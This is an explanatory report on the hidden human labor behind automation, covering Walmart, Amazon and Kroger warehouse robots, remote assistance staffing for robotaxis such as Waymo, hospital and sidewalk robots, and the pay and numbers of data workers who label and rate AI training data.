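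All the sites belong to Amazon, so the result may be due as much to the company's speed targets as to its robots. An operator could use the same machines and set a slower pace, though it would save less labor. According to a New York analysis cited in Issue Number One, Amazon's injury rates are higher than those of other employers, partly because of its own practices. The whole sector is also hazardous. US warehousing had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with an average of 2.6 for all jobs.

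Workers in automated sites were also less engaged and less satisfied. René de Koster, an emeritus professor of logistics at Erasmus University Rotterdam, told Issue Number One that the work left over for people is not always the most interesting and may put more strain on them. This is a plausible result of automating whatever is easiest for a machine, which leaves people with a mixture of awkward items and interruptions that nobody designed as a job.

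In February 2026, 2.1% of US workers in transportation, warehousing and utilities quit their jobs, a rate that would add up to about a quarter of the workforce over a year. An employer that wants fewer pickers can stop replacing those who leave, but it also loses experienced responders and technicians who know which conveyor jams in humid weather or which robot needs two restarts. A replacement can learn to pick within days, but may need much longer to gain that knowledge.

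### Walmart's breakdowns

Walmart has struggled to automate its warehouses for about ten years, according to Nassauer (2026) in *For Walmart, Replacing Humans With Robots Is a Multibillion-Dollar Struggle* (Wall Street Journal, October 8). More than 140,000 people work in these warehouses. One of their tasks is "breakpack", taking items out of a cardboard box to send them on individually. People find it easy, but Walmart and its robotics suppliers tested several systems that either didn't work or cost too much. They eventually designed small wheeled robots with sensors for motion and obstacles, which Walmart is installing in more than a dozen warehouses.

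These robots break down too often. The shipping boxes that Walmart has used for years are too big for the automated systems, and some products, such as large bags of dog food, don't fit either. Rob Montgomery, who runs supply-chain operations for Walmart in the US, called the current stage "peak complexity".

Part of the difficulty is temporary. Managers have to rebuild warehouses that are still supplying stores, according to *הרובוטים של וולמארט לא מצליחים להרים שק מזון לכלבים* (2026), a summary of the Journal's article by the Israeli news site ynet. During the conversion, a site needs much of its old workforce as well as technicians for its new machines. Oversize goods are a more lasting problem because Walmart will presumably keep selling dog food. It can keep a manual area for such products or pay for a different machine.

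Smaller boxes would solve another problem but create work for suppliers. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Walmart Are Turning Retail Efficiency Into Someone Else's Expense* (2026) argues that Walmart's automation could require suppliers to spend more on packaging and infrastructure. If a supplier has to pack the same goods into twice as many boxes, its workers take on some of the labor saved in Walmart's warehouse.

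At Walmart's automated warehouses, the cost of mechanical and electrical engineers exceeds the payroll for unskilled workers, according to unnamed Walmart sources in the Journal's account, as reported by Tangermann (2026) in *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities*. The comparison is presumably between the total cost of each group, since it would be unremarkable for one engineer to earn more than one picker.

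The reported claim that engineers now cost more than workers could be a sign of either success or failure. Walmart has about 700 workers in each of its roughly 200 supply-chain buildings. Suppose a building had 700 workers at $21 an hour and 20 engineers at $45, for a total of $15,600 an hour, and automation left it with 150 workers and 75 engineers. The engineers would now cost $3,375 an hour and the workers $3,150, but total pay would have fallen by 58%. If all 700 workers had stayed, it would take at least 327 engineers to cost more than them, and total pay would have roughly doubled. Headcounts would be needed to tell which case applies. The first seems closer to the truth, because hundreds of engineers in one warehouse would be extraordinary.

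Walmart's executives expect the number of frontline workers to fall eventually, with most of the remaining jobs in management and equipment maintenance. According to ynet, they don't foresee layoffs because turnover is high, and growing sales may require similar staffing. Vuocolo reports in *Walmart's investment in automation is set to peak in the coming year* that the company spent more than $330 million to modernize its warehouse in Opelousas, Louisiana, kept the workforce and moved people into jobs that involve robotics. This is consistent with the executives' expectations so far, but it is weak evidence about later hiring, since the effect of automation may appear only when the current staff leave.

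### Why Walmart bought more robots

On October 29, 2026, Walmart committed about $6 billion more to Symbotic to add automation at 25 of its regional distribution centers and in selected markets elsewhere in the Americas. EconoTimes' *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement* (2026) reports that Walmart will pay extra for software licenses and support, operations and maintenance, and spare parts. Under a 2025 contract for store pickup systems, Walmart also pays separately for software maintenance and spare parts, in addition to the cost of installation and a profit, according to Symbotic.

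Walmart knows that the machines will need upkeep for as long as they run, and has agreed to pay for it. Whether the investment makes sense depends on how much the machines can save. If each of the 25 centers had the average 700 workers, they would employ 17,500 people. At the sector's average of $25.37 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, wages would total about $890 million annually. Spread over ten years, the $6 billion investment is $600 million a year. To cover that alone, before any maintenance costs, labor savings would have to reach about two thirds of the wage bill. Over twenty years, they would have to reach about one third.

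These figures are rough because regional centers probably employ more people than Walmart's average building, the wages exclude benefits, and some of the money will go to other sites. But a 2022 agreement worth about $6.1 billion already covers systems in all 42 regional centers, so the total cost to recover is higher than calculated here. The savings from removing pickers would probably not pay back the investment quickly.

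Walmart also expects savings that don't depend on how many people work in the building. Its finance chief, John David Rainey, named inventory and labor as the company's two largest costs, Vuocolo reports. Denser storage and faster replenishment would let Walmart hold less stock for the same sales. Some centers had also recently retired conveyor systems that had run for 20 to 30 years, so Walmart would have had to buy new equipment for them even if it hadn't chosen Symbotic's machines.

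The breakdowns may also involve equipment that is partly different from what the purchase orders cover. The Journal described small robots that sort individual products, while the orders are for systems that handle goods that don't need refrigeration. The new agreement sets aside $125 million to develop better racks and improve picking and the flow of goods, so some of the money will go toward weak points like those Nassauer described. Walmart has already automated about half of the volume in its US e-commerce fulfillment centers, according to Vuocolo. At that stage, a company gains little by stopping and running two systems indefinitely.

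The commitment is still weak evidence that the machines work well. Ehsan (2026), in *Walmart's Robot Warehouse Partner Symbotic Just Had Its First Profitable Year*, notes that Walmart owns a stake in Symbotic, so it gains when its supplier does. Walmart is also competing with Amazon in what a market analyst quoted by the Journal called an "arms race", and may be investing out of fear of falling behind. Symbotic will earn the revenue over more than a decade, which gives both companies time to fix the faults but also delays any clear answer about how well the machines work.

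### Kroger's write-off

The investment failed at Kroger, an American supermarket chain. Kroger built warehouses for home delivery with Ocado, a British company whose robots run on a grid above stacks of bins and lift out groceries for pickers to pack. In November 2025, Kroger announced that it would close three of these warehouses and rely more on its stores and on delivery companies, and it recorded a charge of $2.6 billion. Tangermann cites this as evidence that retailers' automation efforts are "crumbling".

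A company writes down an asset when it no longer expects the asset to earn back its value in the accounts. The reason may be expensive repairs, too few customers or a cheaper alternative, so Kroger's charge doesn't measure the cost of maintaining the robots. Kroger's response suggests that the problem was too few customers. One of the three warehouses it closed was in Florida, where Kroger had almost no stores and had to attract shoppers from scratch. Ocado's own grocery business has used the same kind of warehouse for years in Britain, which is much more densely populated than the United States.

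Maintenance can add to the losses from weak demand, because most of its cost doesn't fall when orders do. A robot grid needs technicians on every shift, whether it is busy or half idle. Suppose a warehouse cost $100 million, which the owner spreads over ten years, and needs $14,000 of maintenance labor a day. Together these come to about $41,000 a day, most of which the owner would still have to pay if orders fell.

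| Orders per day | Building and machines, per order | Maintenance labor, per order | Total per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $5.48 | $2.80 | $8.28 |
| 2,000 | $13.70 | $7.00 | $20.70 |

Losing 60% of orders adds $12.42 to the cost of each remaining order, and about a third of the increase is maintenance labor. If the warehouse had stayed full but needed twice as much maintenance, the cost per order would have risen by only $2.80. In this example, maintenance would have to cost more than five times as much as planned to raise the cost per order by as much as the fall in orders does.

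Real figures could change the proportions. If Kroger's robots broke down so often that orders arrived late, poor maintenance might even have caused some of the weak demand. The warehouses' availability records would show such frequent breakdowns. If breakdowns were less frequent, too few orders is the better explanation for the write-off.

Walmart's regional centers face much less of this risk. They supply thousands of existing stores whose sales Walmart can forecast fairly well, so the machines should stay busy from the start. The centers' results will depend more on the machines' reliability, and therefore on the technicians.

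## People who step in when a machine is stuck

Warehouse staff can usually walk to a machine that has stopped. Robotaxis and delivery robots travel across cities, so the companies that run them resolve most problems remotely and send someone out only when that fails. The number of people needed depends on how often the machines need help, how long each case lasts and how long a machine can safely wait.

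### Advice, teleoperation and rescue

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles how they use remote workers. The companies described tasks ranging from answering a yes-or-no question to driving the car.

Remote specialists at Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, can advise a truck but have no means of steering, braking or accelerating it (Aurora, 2026). When a truck meets an unusual road closure, for example, a specialist can supply information or suggest what to do. At May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for public transit, remote staff approve or suggest maneuvers that fall outside a vehicle's pre-approved behavior.

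Tesla's remote staff can do more. They can nudge a car a short distance forward or back, and as a last resort they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is going 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla justifies this by saying that moving a badly placed car remotely is quicker than waiting for a first responder or a Tesla field worker.

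Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops in the travel lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can make it roll forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it reaches the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

When remote help fails, someone has to go to the vehicle.

| Form of help | Who controls the movement | Effect of a slow connection | Main cost |
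|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The machine | The answer arrives a little later | A few seconds of a remote worker's time |
| Teleoperation | The remote worker | The worker steers by an outdated picture | The worker's full attention while the machine moves |
| Physical rescue | A person on the spot | None | Travel |

Teleoperation has speed limits because of the connection delay. With a 0.3-second delay, a car going 10 mph travels about 4 feet before the remote driver sees where it is, while a car going 35 mph travels about 15 feet.

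### One request from a robotaxi

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car's software cannot tell which lane they close, so it sends a request for help. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. The agents wait in a common pool for the next request rather than watching particular cars.

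The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. When cones close a lane, the agent only has to indicate which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a certain lane or draw a path for it to consider. On one narrow, blocked street, an agent guided a car into a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to make room for a truck.

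The software keeps driving while the agent looks at the scene, and may settle the question before the agent answers, for instance because the obstacle moves. Waymo stated in its letter to Markey that this happens with the vast majority of requests. The cars also send requests as an extra check when the software could confidently proceed without help, so a request doesn't always mean that a car is stuck.

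If the advice arrives in time, the software checks it against its own sensor data before acting on it. In a Waymo video, a car delayed a suggested maneuver because a cyclist was about to enter its path. After answering, the agent returns to the pool. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The median one-way transmission delay is 0.15 seconds for its US centers and 0.25 seconds for its centers in the Philippines, so a round trip to the Philippines takes about 0.2 seconds longer.

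Sometimes the advice doesn't get the car moving, and a roadside crew has to come and retrieve it manually. After a crash, the US-based Event Response Team talks to the police and the rider and arranges towing. If the connection fails altogether, the software looks for a safe place to pull over.

### How many people must be on call

The minimum number of staff follows from a simple formula:

staff needed if never idle = requests per hour × handling time in hours

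If a fleet sends 1,200 requests an hour and each takes an agent 30 seconds, the requests create 10 hours of work every hour, enough to occupy 10 agents. Engineers call this number the offered load.

Ten agents would not be enough in practice because requests arrive unevenly. Agents who are idle in a quiet minute cannot use that time to answer requests that arrive in the next busy minute, so the queue would tend to grow without limit.

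The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how much spare capacity is necessary for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. His Erlang C formula gives the probability that a request has to wait when *c* agents share an offered load of *a*:

probability of waiting = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X)

where X = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1. The average wait is this probability times the handling time, divided by (c − a). The formula assumes that requests come independently at a steady average rate, that most are short and a few are long, and that any free agent can take any request. For the fleet above, it gives these results:

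| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Time agents spend idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 20 seconds | 9% |
| 12 | 45% | 7 seconds | 17% |
| 13 | 29% | 3 seconds | 23% |
| 15 | 10% | 0.6 seconds | 33% |

An operator that wants to answer nine out of ten requests from its driverless cars immediately has to pay 15 people to do the work of 10. They are idle a third of the time, but the extra staff keep the cars' waits short.

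Larger pools of agents need proportionally less spare capacity. To keep the share of waiting requests near 10%, a load of 1 takes 3 agents, a load of 10 takes 15, and a load of 100 takes 115. Ten separate teams with a load of 10 each would need 150 agents, 35 more than a single team handling the whole load. This is a good reason to serve every city from one pool, as Waymo does, although Waymo's certification rules prevent some agents from taking some requests.

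A company can also limit demand for remote help. Zoox, a robotaxi maker, wrote in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they are overloaded, it calls in more people, moves sessions to another center or makes fewer robotaxis available, so a shortage of remote staff can directly limit the working fleet. The Erlang formula is also unreliable when a power cut or flood leaves many cars stuck at once, because their requests for help don't arrive independently.

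### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) is unusual in giving enough figures to estimate how much remote labor a fleet uses. As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time. Its 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

There are about 43 vehicles per agent, but many are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. If the cars average 20 mph, about 1,190 are moving at a time, or 17 per agent.

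Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours a week, or 42.3 million seconds. That is at most 10.6 agent-seconds per mile and 1.8 agent-minutes per ride. A human taxi driver averaging 20 mph spends 180 seconds on every mile.

These figures are upper limits because the agents are sometimes idle. If the 70 formed a single pool and about one request in ten had to wait, they would be busy about 83% of the time according to the Erlang formula, which lowers the limit to 8.8 seconds per mile. The true figure is probably even lower because demand varies over the day.

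Even a low upper limit on agent time is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. Agents could answer almost one request per mile if each took 10 seconds, or one every 3.4 miles if each took 30 seconds. The cars drive about 10 miles per ride, including empty trips, so Waymo's figures are equally consistent with a fleet that gets help several times on every ride and one that seldom gets help but whose agents spend most of their time waiting.

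The calculation also leaves out everyone who works on the cars in person: roadside crews, cleaners and technicians. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker whose job includes cleaning human feces from the back seats. Better driving software will not remove that task. Waymo wrote to Markey that remote agents are a relatively small portion of its fleet support staff, which also includes mechanics, electricians and security personnel.

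The depot work may well take more hours than the remote work. The agents work 11,760 hours a week, or about 34 minutes a day for each of the 3,000 cars. Depot workers put in more hours if they spend longer than that cleaning, charging and repairing the average car. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for breaks and vacations.

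### The missing intervention rates

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles use remote help and how often that help changes what the vehicle does. None of the companies disclosed its intervention rate, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Several companies called the numbers trade secrets. May Mobility added that companies don't measure them in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't relevant to judging its software, because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers.

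Both arguments have some force. A cautious car that requests help whenever its software has low confidence would look worse in such statistics than a reckless one that proceeds anyway. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changes the driving plan, which would largely solve Waymo's problem. The secrecy also makes it harder to estimate how much the cars depend on people, because the workload formula needs the request rate and the handling time, and the companies withhold at least the request rate.

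They were more open about their connections and staff, as the table shows. Delays are one-way, in milliseconds, and a dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case | Driver's license required |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | US |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 | – | US |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 | – | Philippine |
| Nuro | 200 | – | US |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | – | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
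| Zoox | – | 333 | US |
| Aurora | – | – | US |
| Tesla | – | – | US |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It notes that nobody has set a corresponding limit for remote advice, and it treats the variation in delay as a safety risk. Delay is a stronger argument against remote driving than against advice. If a car has already stopped and an agent needs several seconds to study the scene, another tenth of a second hardly matters. It could matter more for a moving car, but Waymo, Zoox and others insist that their cars never need remote help to avoid a collision.

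The license requirement also raises the question of whether an agent knows the traffic rules where the car is. Waymo says it trains its Philippine agents, who make up about half of the total, on local road rules. Comparing their error rates with those of US-licensed agents would show whether this training works as well as a US license, but Waymo has not published these rates.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to investigate the autonomous vehicle industry's remote assistance practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, connection delays and reporting. Of these, mandatory reporting would help most with measuring how much the fleets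 depend on people.

### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has described a case in which the software followed such advice.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car met a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but nobody crashed.

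Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB reported that the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the case isn't evidence against overseas staff. A delay is also unlikely to explain the mistake, because the bus was standing still in clear daylight with its signals on. The agent more likely misread the scene or answered too quickly. Waymo evaluates its agents on correctness and handling time, which may encourage quick answers. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

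The companies' safeguard works best when the software can check the advice independently. If an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, the car can wait. In Austin, the software had requested help with a fact it could not confidently determine, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The same will be true of many requests, since a car is less likely to request help when its software can determine the answer.

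A company could reduce such errors by asking two agents each critical question and keeping the car stopped unless they agree. If each agent were wrong on one question in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about one question in a million. Their mistakes would not be fully independent, because both would see the same video. Using two agents would also double the labor on those questions.

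Remote staff can't help if the software doesn't detect that it needs them. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic. In one incident, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. California had already banned the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways. A low number of requests for help can therefore mean that the software copes well or that it misses problems, and telling the difference requires crash and violation records.

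### Sidewalk robots, picking arms and open doors

Sidewalk delivery robots are lighter and slower than cars, but at least some have needed much more supervision. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025), a study of the economics of robot delivery, reproduces passages from the financial filings of Serve Robotics, which delivers restaurant meals in Los Angeles. In 2023 and early 2024, one remote supervisor could monitor up to four moving robots. The robots could navigate over 80% of their operating environment on their own, and supervisors helped with the rest, such as street crossings and blocked paths. Fewer than one delivery in 500 required physical help, for example because of a flat battery or damage.

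Serve estimated that a robot working 12 hours a day could make 20 to 30 deliveries. With one supervisor for every four robots, each delivery would take 6 to 9 minutes of supervision. If each physical rescue takes an hour, rescues add no more than about 7 seconds of labor per delivery. Nearly all the support labor therefore went into watching robots that were working normally.

Some automated systems have people monitor the machines continuously, while Waymo's agents respond to requests and don't monitor the other cars. Continuous monitoring takes more labor as the number of machines grows, even if they rarely get stuck. The labor of answering requests grows with the number of requests, so better software reduces it directly.

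Without supervisors, the rescue rate could be far higher. Kim and colleagues tested seven navigation systems in a simulated city, and the one that completed the most deliveries successfully needed physical rescue in 20 of 100 runs. On a real robot, the same system needed rescue in two of eight runs. These were research systems on other routes, so the gap between their rescue rates and Serve's can't be attributed to supervision alone.

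Remote help for warehouse picking arms is cheaper because a stationary arm can wait safely. Plus One Robotics' crew chiefs, the remote workers described earlier, need about ten seconds per request. An arm that handles 1,000 packages an hour and needs help with 2% of them would take 200 seconds of a crew chief's time each hour, so one person could serve up to 18 arms. If someone had to walk to the arm and spend three minutes on each request, the 20 requests would take the whole hour. The arm would need a full-time attendant, and it would make more sense to have that person pick the packages.

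Some exceptions, however trivial, have to be fixed by hand. A robotaxi cannot leave if a passenger leaves a door open. In early 2026, Waymo confirmed a pilot program in Atlanta in which DoorDash delivery couriers could be paid to close its cars' doors. The task takes seconds, and almost all the paid time is travel. By using nearby couriers, Waymo avoids keeping its own crews waiting around the city, but this labor is easy to miss in a count of its staff. Motorized doors would eliminate the job.

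### Hospital robots and busy staff

Remote agents have no other duties while they wait for requests, but many robots rely on people who already have other work. A company or hospital that ignores this may use its robots badly.

Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, ran a simulation based on 33,079 transport requests recorded at the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. In it, two robots worked alongside human transporters, who carry samples, medication and supplies between departments. Each robot trip needed someone to load the robot and someone to receive the item, and some trips also required cleaning. These tasks are routine, unlike helping a stuck robot, but here too the robot waits if nobody is free.

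In Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, a dispatch program assigned each request to a person or a robot by forecasting how late deliveries would be. One version of the program included the time staff would spend helping the robots with loading and receiving. Another left that time out, although the simulated staff still had to do the work. Siwek and Świetlicka measured lateness in minutes per request, counting urgent samples four times.

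| Dispatch rule | Requests given to robots | Weighted lateness | Calls on staff per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry everything | 0% | 0.97 | 0 |
| Forecast includes staff help | 0.74% | 1.08 | 6.5 |
| Forecast omits staff help | 1.89% | 1.24 | 16.5 |
| Forecast omits staff help, with robot trips cut to match | 0.73% | 1.17 | 6.8 |
| Forecast includes staff help, and staff must be free | 0.40% | 0.99 | 3.6 |

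Leaving staff help out of the forecast raised lateness by 15%. Part of the increase came from using the robots too often, since they were slower than people. But even with the same number of robot trips, this program made worse choices. It tended to give urgent samples to robots when all the transporters were busy, because its forecast didn't include the robots' need for help. The robots then had to wait for those same transporters. Where transporters provided the help, more than 90% of these robot trips were late.

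The best robot rule used a robot only if someone was free at both ends. It roughly halved the calls on staff and did almost as well as human transport alone, mostly because it used the robots less. No robot rule did better than human transport on average. The robots also did worse when Siwek and Świetlicka reduced the number of transporters, because the robots relied on the same scarce staff. A hospital that buys such robots to cope with a staff shortage could therefore be disappointed.

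The program in which transporters helped the robots saved less than five minutes of staff time a day, and the transporters' other duties suffered as much as before. These results depend on assumed handling times and come from a single hospital where transport wasn't a bottleneck. Staff time per trip was the main obstacle in the simulation, so a robot that could unload itself would change the outcome.

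### Whether machines need less help over time

Companies have good reason to reduce requests for help, and they can use each answer to do so. Motional, a robotaxi developer, can turn paths that its agents have reviewed into training data, much as Plus One does with its crew chiefs' drawings. Waymo states in its letter that its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially and that it expects further large improvements, but it gives no figures.

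The share of Motional's remote sessions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by early 2026, after improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. If all other kinds of request had stayed equally common, the total number of sessions would have fallen by 89%, but it could have fallen much less if they had become more common, perhaps because the cars drove in harder places. The change shows that a company can nearly eliminate a frequent type of exception, but not how much help its cars still need.

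The clearest public rate comes from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, which confirmed to CNBC in November 2023 that its cars received human assistance every four to five miles. Waymo's ceiling of 10.6 agent-seconds per mile would allow the same rate if each request took less than about 48 seconds. These figures therefore don't show whether Waymo's cars needed help less often in 2026 than Cruise's did in 2023.

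Total agent hours also depend on how many miles a fleet drives. In May 2024, Waymo's cars drove tens of thousands of miles a day without a human driver. By February 2026 they drove over 570,000 a day, more than five times as many. To keep the same number of agents, Waymo would have had to cut agent time per mile by more than 80%.

Expansion also brings new exceptions. Waymo operated in six US cities in February 2026 and was deploying cars in 15 by August, when The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept encountering situations they had no script for. A company's average rate of human assistance can rise when it enters a difficult city and fall when it leaves a difficult type of road, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway driving across the United States in November 2026. A fair test would follow the same streets over several years.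 Failing that, Waymo could again publish its agent numbers and weekly mileage, which would at least show whether the upper limit on agent time per mile has fallen since February.

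## Data work and ghost work

Remote agents who help robotaxis create records that help train the next version of the software. Many other people create such records as their whole job. Usually no machine needs their answers in real time, so their work is harder to notice than a remote agent's, and they are much harder to count.

### Ghost work and data work

In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied small paid tasks assigned to people through software. A company's program sends a task to an online platform, a worker completes it, and the answer comes back in the same form a computer would return. In one of the book's examples, a ride-hailing driver shaves off his beard, and the app can no longer match his selfie to the photograph on file. A worker in India compares the two pictures and decides whether they show the same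 man. The driver and his passenger have no reason to think a person was involved.

Much of the labor behind AI isn't disguised, though writers often call all of it "ghost work." Work counts as data work because of what it produces, and as ghost work if the customer believes a machine did it, so the two categories only partly overlap.

| | Customers know that people do it | Customers believe a machine does it |
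|---|---|---|
| It produces data for AI | A lawyer writes test problems for an AI laboratory | A reviewer labels video from a shop with automatic checkout |
| It produces no training data | A clerk takes orders by telephone | A contractor secretly types in orders for a "fully automated" shopping app |

AI laboratories that buy labels know they are paying for human work. The companies that sell such data advertise their workers' degrees and forbid those workers to use chatbots. People who use the finished model may never think about the labelers, but they don't mistake the labelers' work for the model's.

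In 2020, the sociologist Antonio Casilli, with Paola Tubaro and another colleague, divided data work into training AI, verifying its output and imitating it. Imitation is the clearest case of ghost work, and it may produce no training data. In *Waiting for Robots* (French 2019, English 2025), Casilli argues that digital platforms move jobs more than they eliminate them, by splitting work into tiny tasks and sending them to people in poorer countries.

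### What data workers do

Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), in *Development of AI*, divide data work into phases: people collect and label data, developers build a model from it, and people verify the results, which leads to a new round of collection.

Collecting data means recording or gathering raw material and discarding what is unusable. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. One of them, an aspiring screenwriter, recorded himself asking a chatbot for an exercise plan while pots and pans clattered in his kitchen, presumably to train speech software to handle noise. Developers of AI agents also pay people to record how they debug code or switch between programs.

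Labeling adds the information that a model is supposed to learn. According to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, workers mark the sentiment of a text, draw boundaries around objects for self-driving cars, and transcribe speech. Labeling a recording precisely takes far longer than playing it. Ernest, another of Dzieza's interviewees, plays one-minute conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marks to the millisecond when each speaker starts and stops. At that speed, labeling 100 hours of audio would take at least 1,000 hours.

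Workers rate a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give answers people prefer. A worker sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answer a person would pick, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. So a limited number of human choices can shape millions of answers. But raters may reward an answer for sounding clever, and Dzieza found that chatbots trained this way were often too unreliable to be useful.

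Expert-written problems are partly a response to this weakness. A computer can check whether a program runs, but there is no such built-in test for a financial analysis, so laboratories pay professionals to create one. An expert writes a request, an ideal answer called a "golden output", and a rubric that lists in detail what a good answer must contain. Some clients want only "stumpers", which are requests that current models fail, while others want a whole simulated workplace. One team invented a mining company that was considering a move into data centers, and a worker on such a project remembered producing emails, minutes and forecasts for 16 hours a day. Another model can use the rubric to grade thousands of attempts, even after the expert has left.

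Checking live output is data work when a worker reviews a sample of the previous day's answers for errors, but it is exception handling when a customer's order is waiting for the worker, even if the employer calls it "annotation".

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos may stay on a platform. They do this mainly to protect the platform's users, but their decisions can also train filters that remove similar material automatically. According to GIZ, repeated exposure to violent material contributes to anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress. Data labelers can face the same material. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of an association of about 800 data labelers in Nairobi, told AFP (2025) that workers have to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them.

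### How many people do it

The most quoted figure, 154 million to 435 million online gig workers worldwide, comes from *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank study by Datta, Chen and colleagues (2023). They wrote that no reliable data source for the number existed, and they used two methods that count different things.

The low figure is an estimate of registered workers, based on data from gig platforms' websites and their web traffic. It leaves out China, according to World Bank slides on the study. The high figure comes from a web survey in 17 countries, extrapolated to the rest of the world. By this method, an estimated 132.5 million people had online gigs as their main work. The total rose to 435 million with people who did gigs on the side, including "marginal" workers, who spend less than ten hours a week on them and earn less than a quarter of their income from them.

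Most of the spread therefore depends on how much work a person must do to be counted. An older estimate described in the full World Bank report put the number at 48 million in 2013, based on revenue and worker data from five leading platforms. The increase since then reflects both real growth and a wider search that included regional platforms and people who don't speak English.

These figures include translators, programmers and designers who find clients online, so none of them is a count of data workers alone. Articles about the people behind AI, such as AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, often quote the range, and readers can easily mistake it for the size of the AI workforce.

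The data annotation industry's revenue is too small to pay 154 million people what Egyptian data workers earn. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that data annotation brought in $8.2 billion to $15.1 billion worldwide in 2024. Even if companies kept nothing, the higher figure would come to $98 for each of 154 million people. A 2024 survey found that Egyptian data workers make about $705 a year. At that level, the industry's estimated revenue would pay for 12 million to 21 million people. The true number of people with comparable earnings from this work is probably far lower, because companies keep part of the money and specialists in rich countries earn much more. The revenue estimate leaves out people whom AI developers employ directly.

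For a widely cited 2018 report, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor, surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries about their pay, hours and background. The survey provides considerable detail about working conditions but little information about how many such workers there are.

Oxford Economics estimates that about 200,000 Americans earned money from data annotation in 2024, and that the industry had another 9,000 full-time jobs. The estimate adjusts for people who work on several platforms, but it relies on data from Scale AI, a large data company that hosts the study on its website. US annotation revenue of $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion comes to between $13,500 and $25,000 per annotator before the companies' costs, so annotation must be a side job for most annotators. In the study's survey of 914 people on Scale's Outlier platform, 94% had other professional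 or academic activities.

The United States accounts for about a third of the revenue, while GIZ finds the workforce concentrated in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America. These findings are compatible because the same money pays for many more hours of work in Nairobi or Cairo than in New York.

### Pay and contracts

*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports what workers earn for routine tasks on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker. The researchers posted a questionnaire as a task on both platforms between May and September 2024 and received 639 complete responses. Respondents earned $1.22 an hour on average and worked 12.3 hours a week. They made about $59 a month, while the legal minimum wage was about $147 a month.

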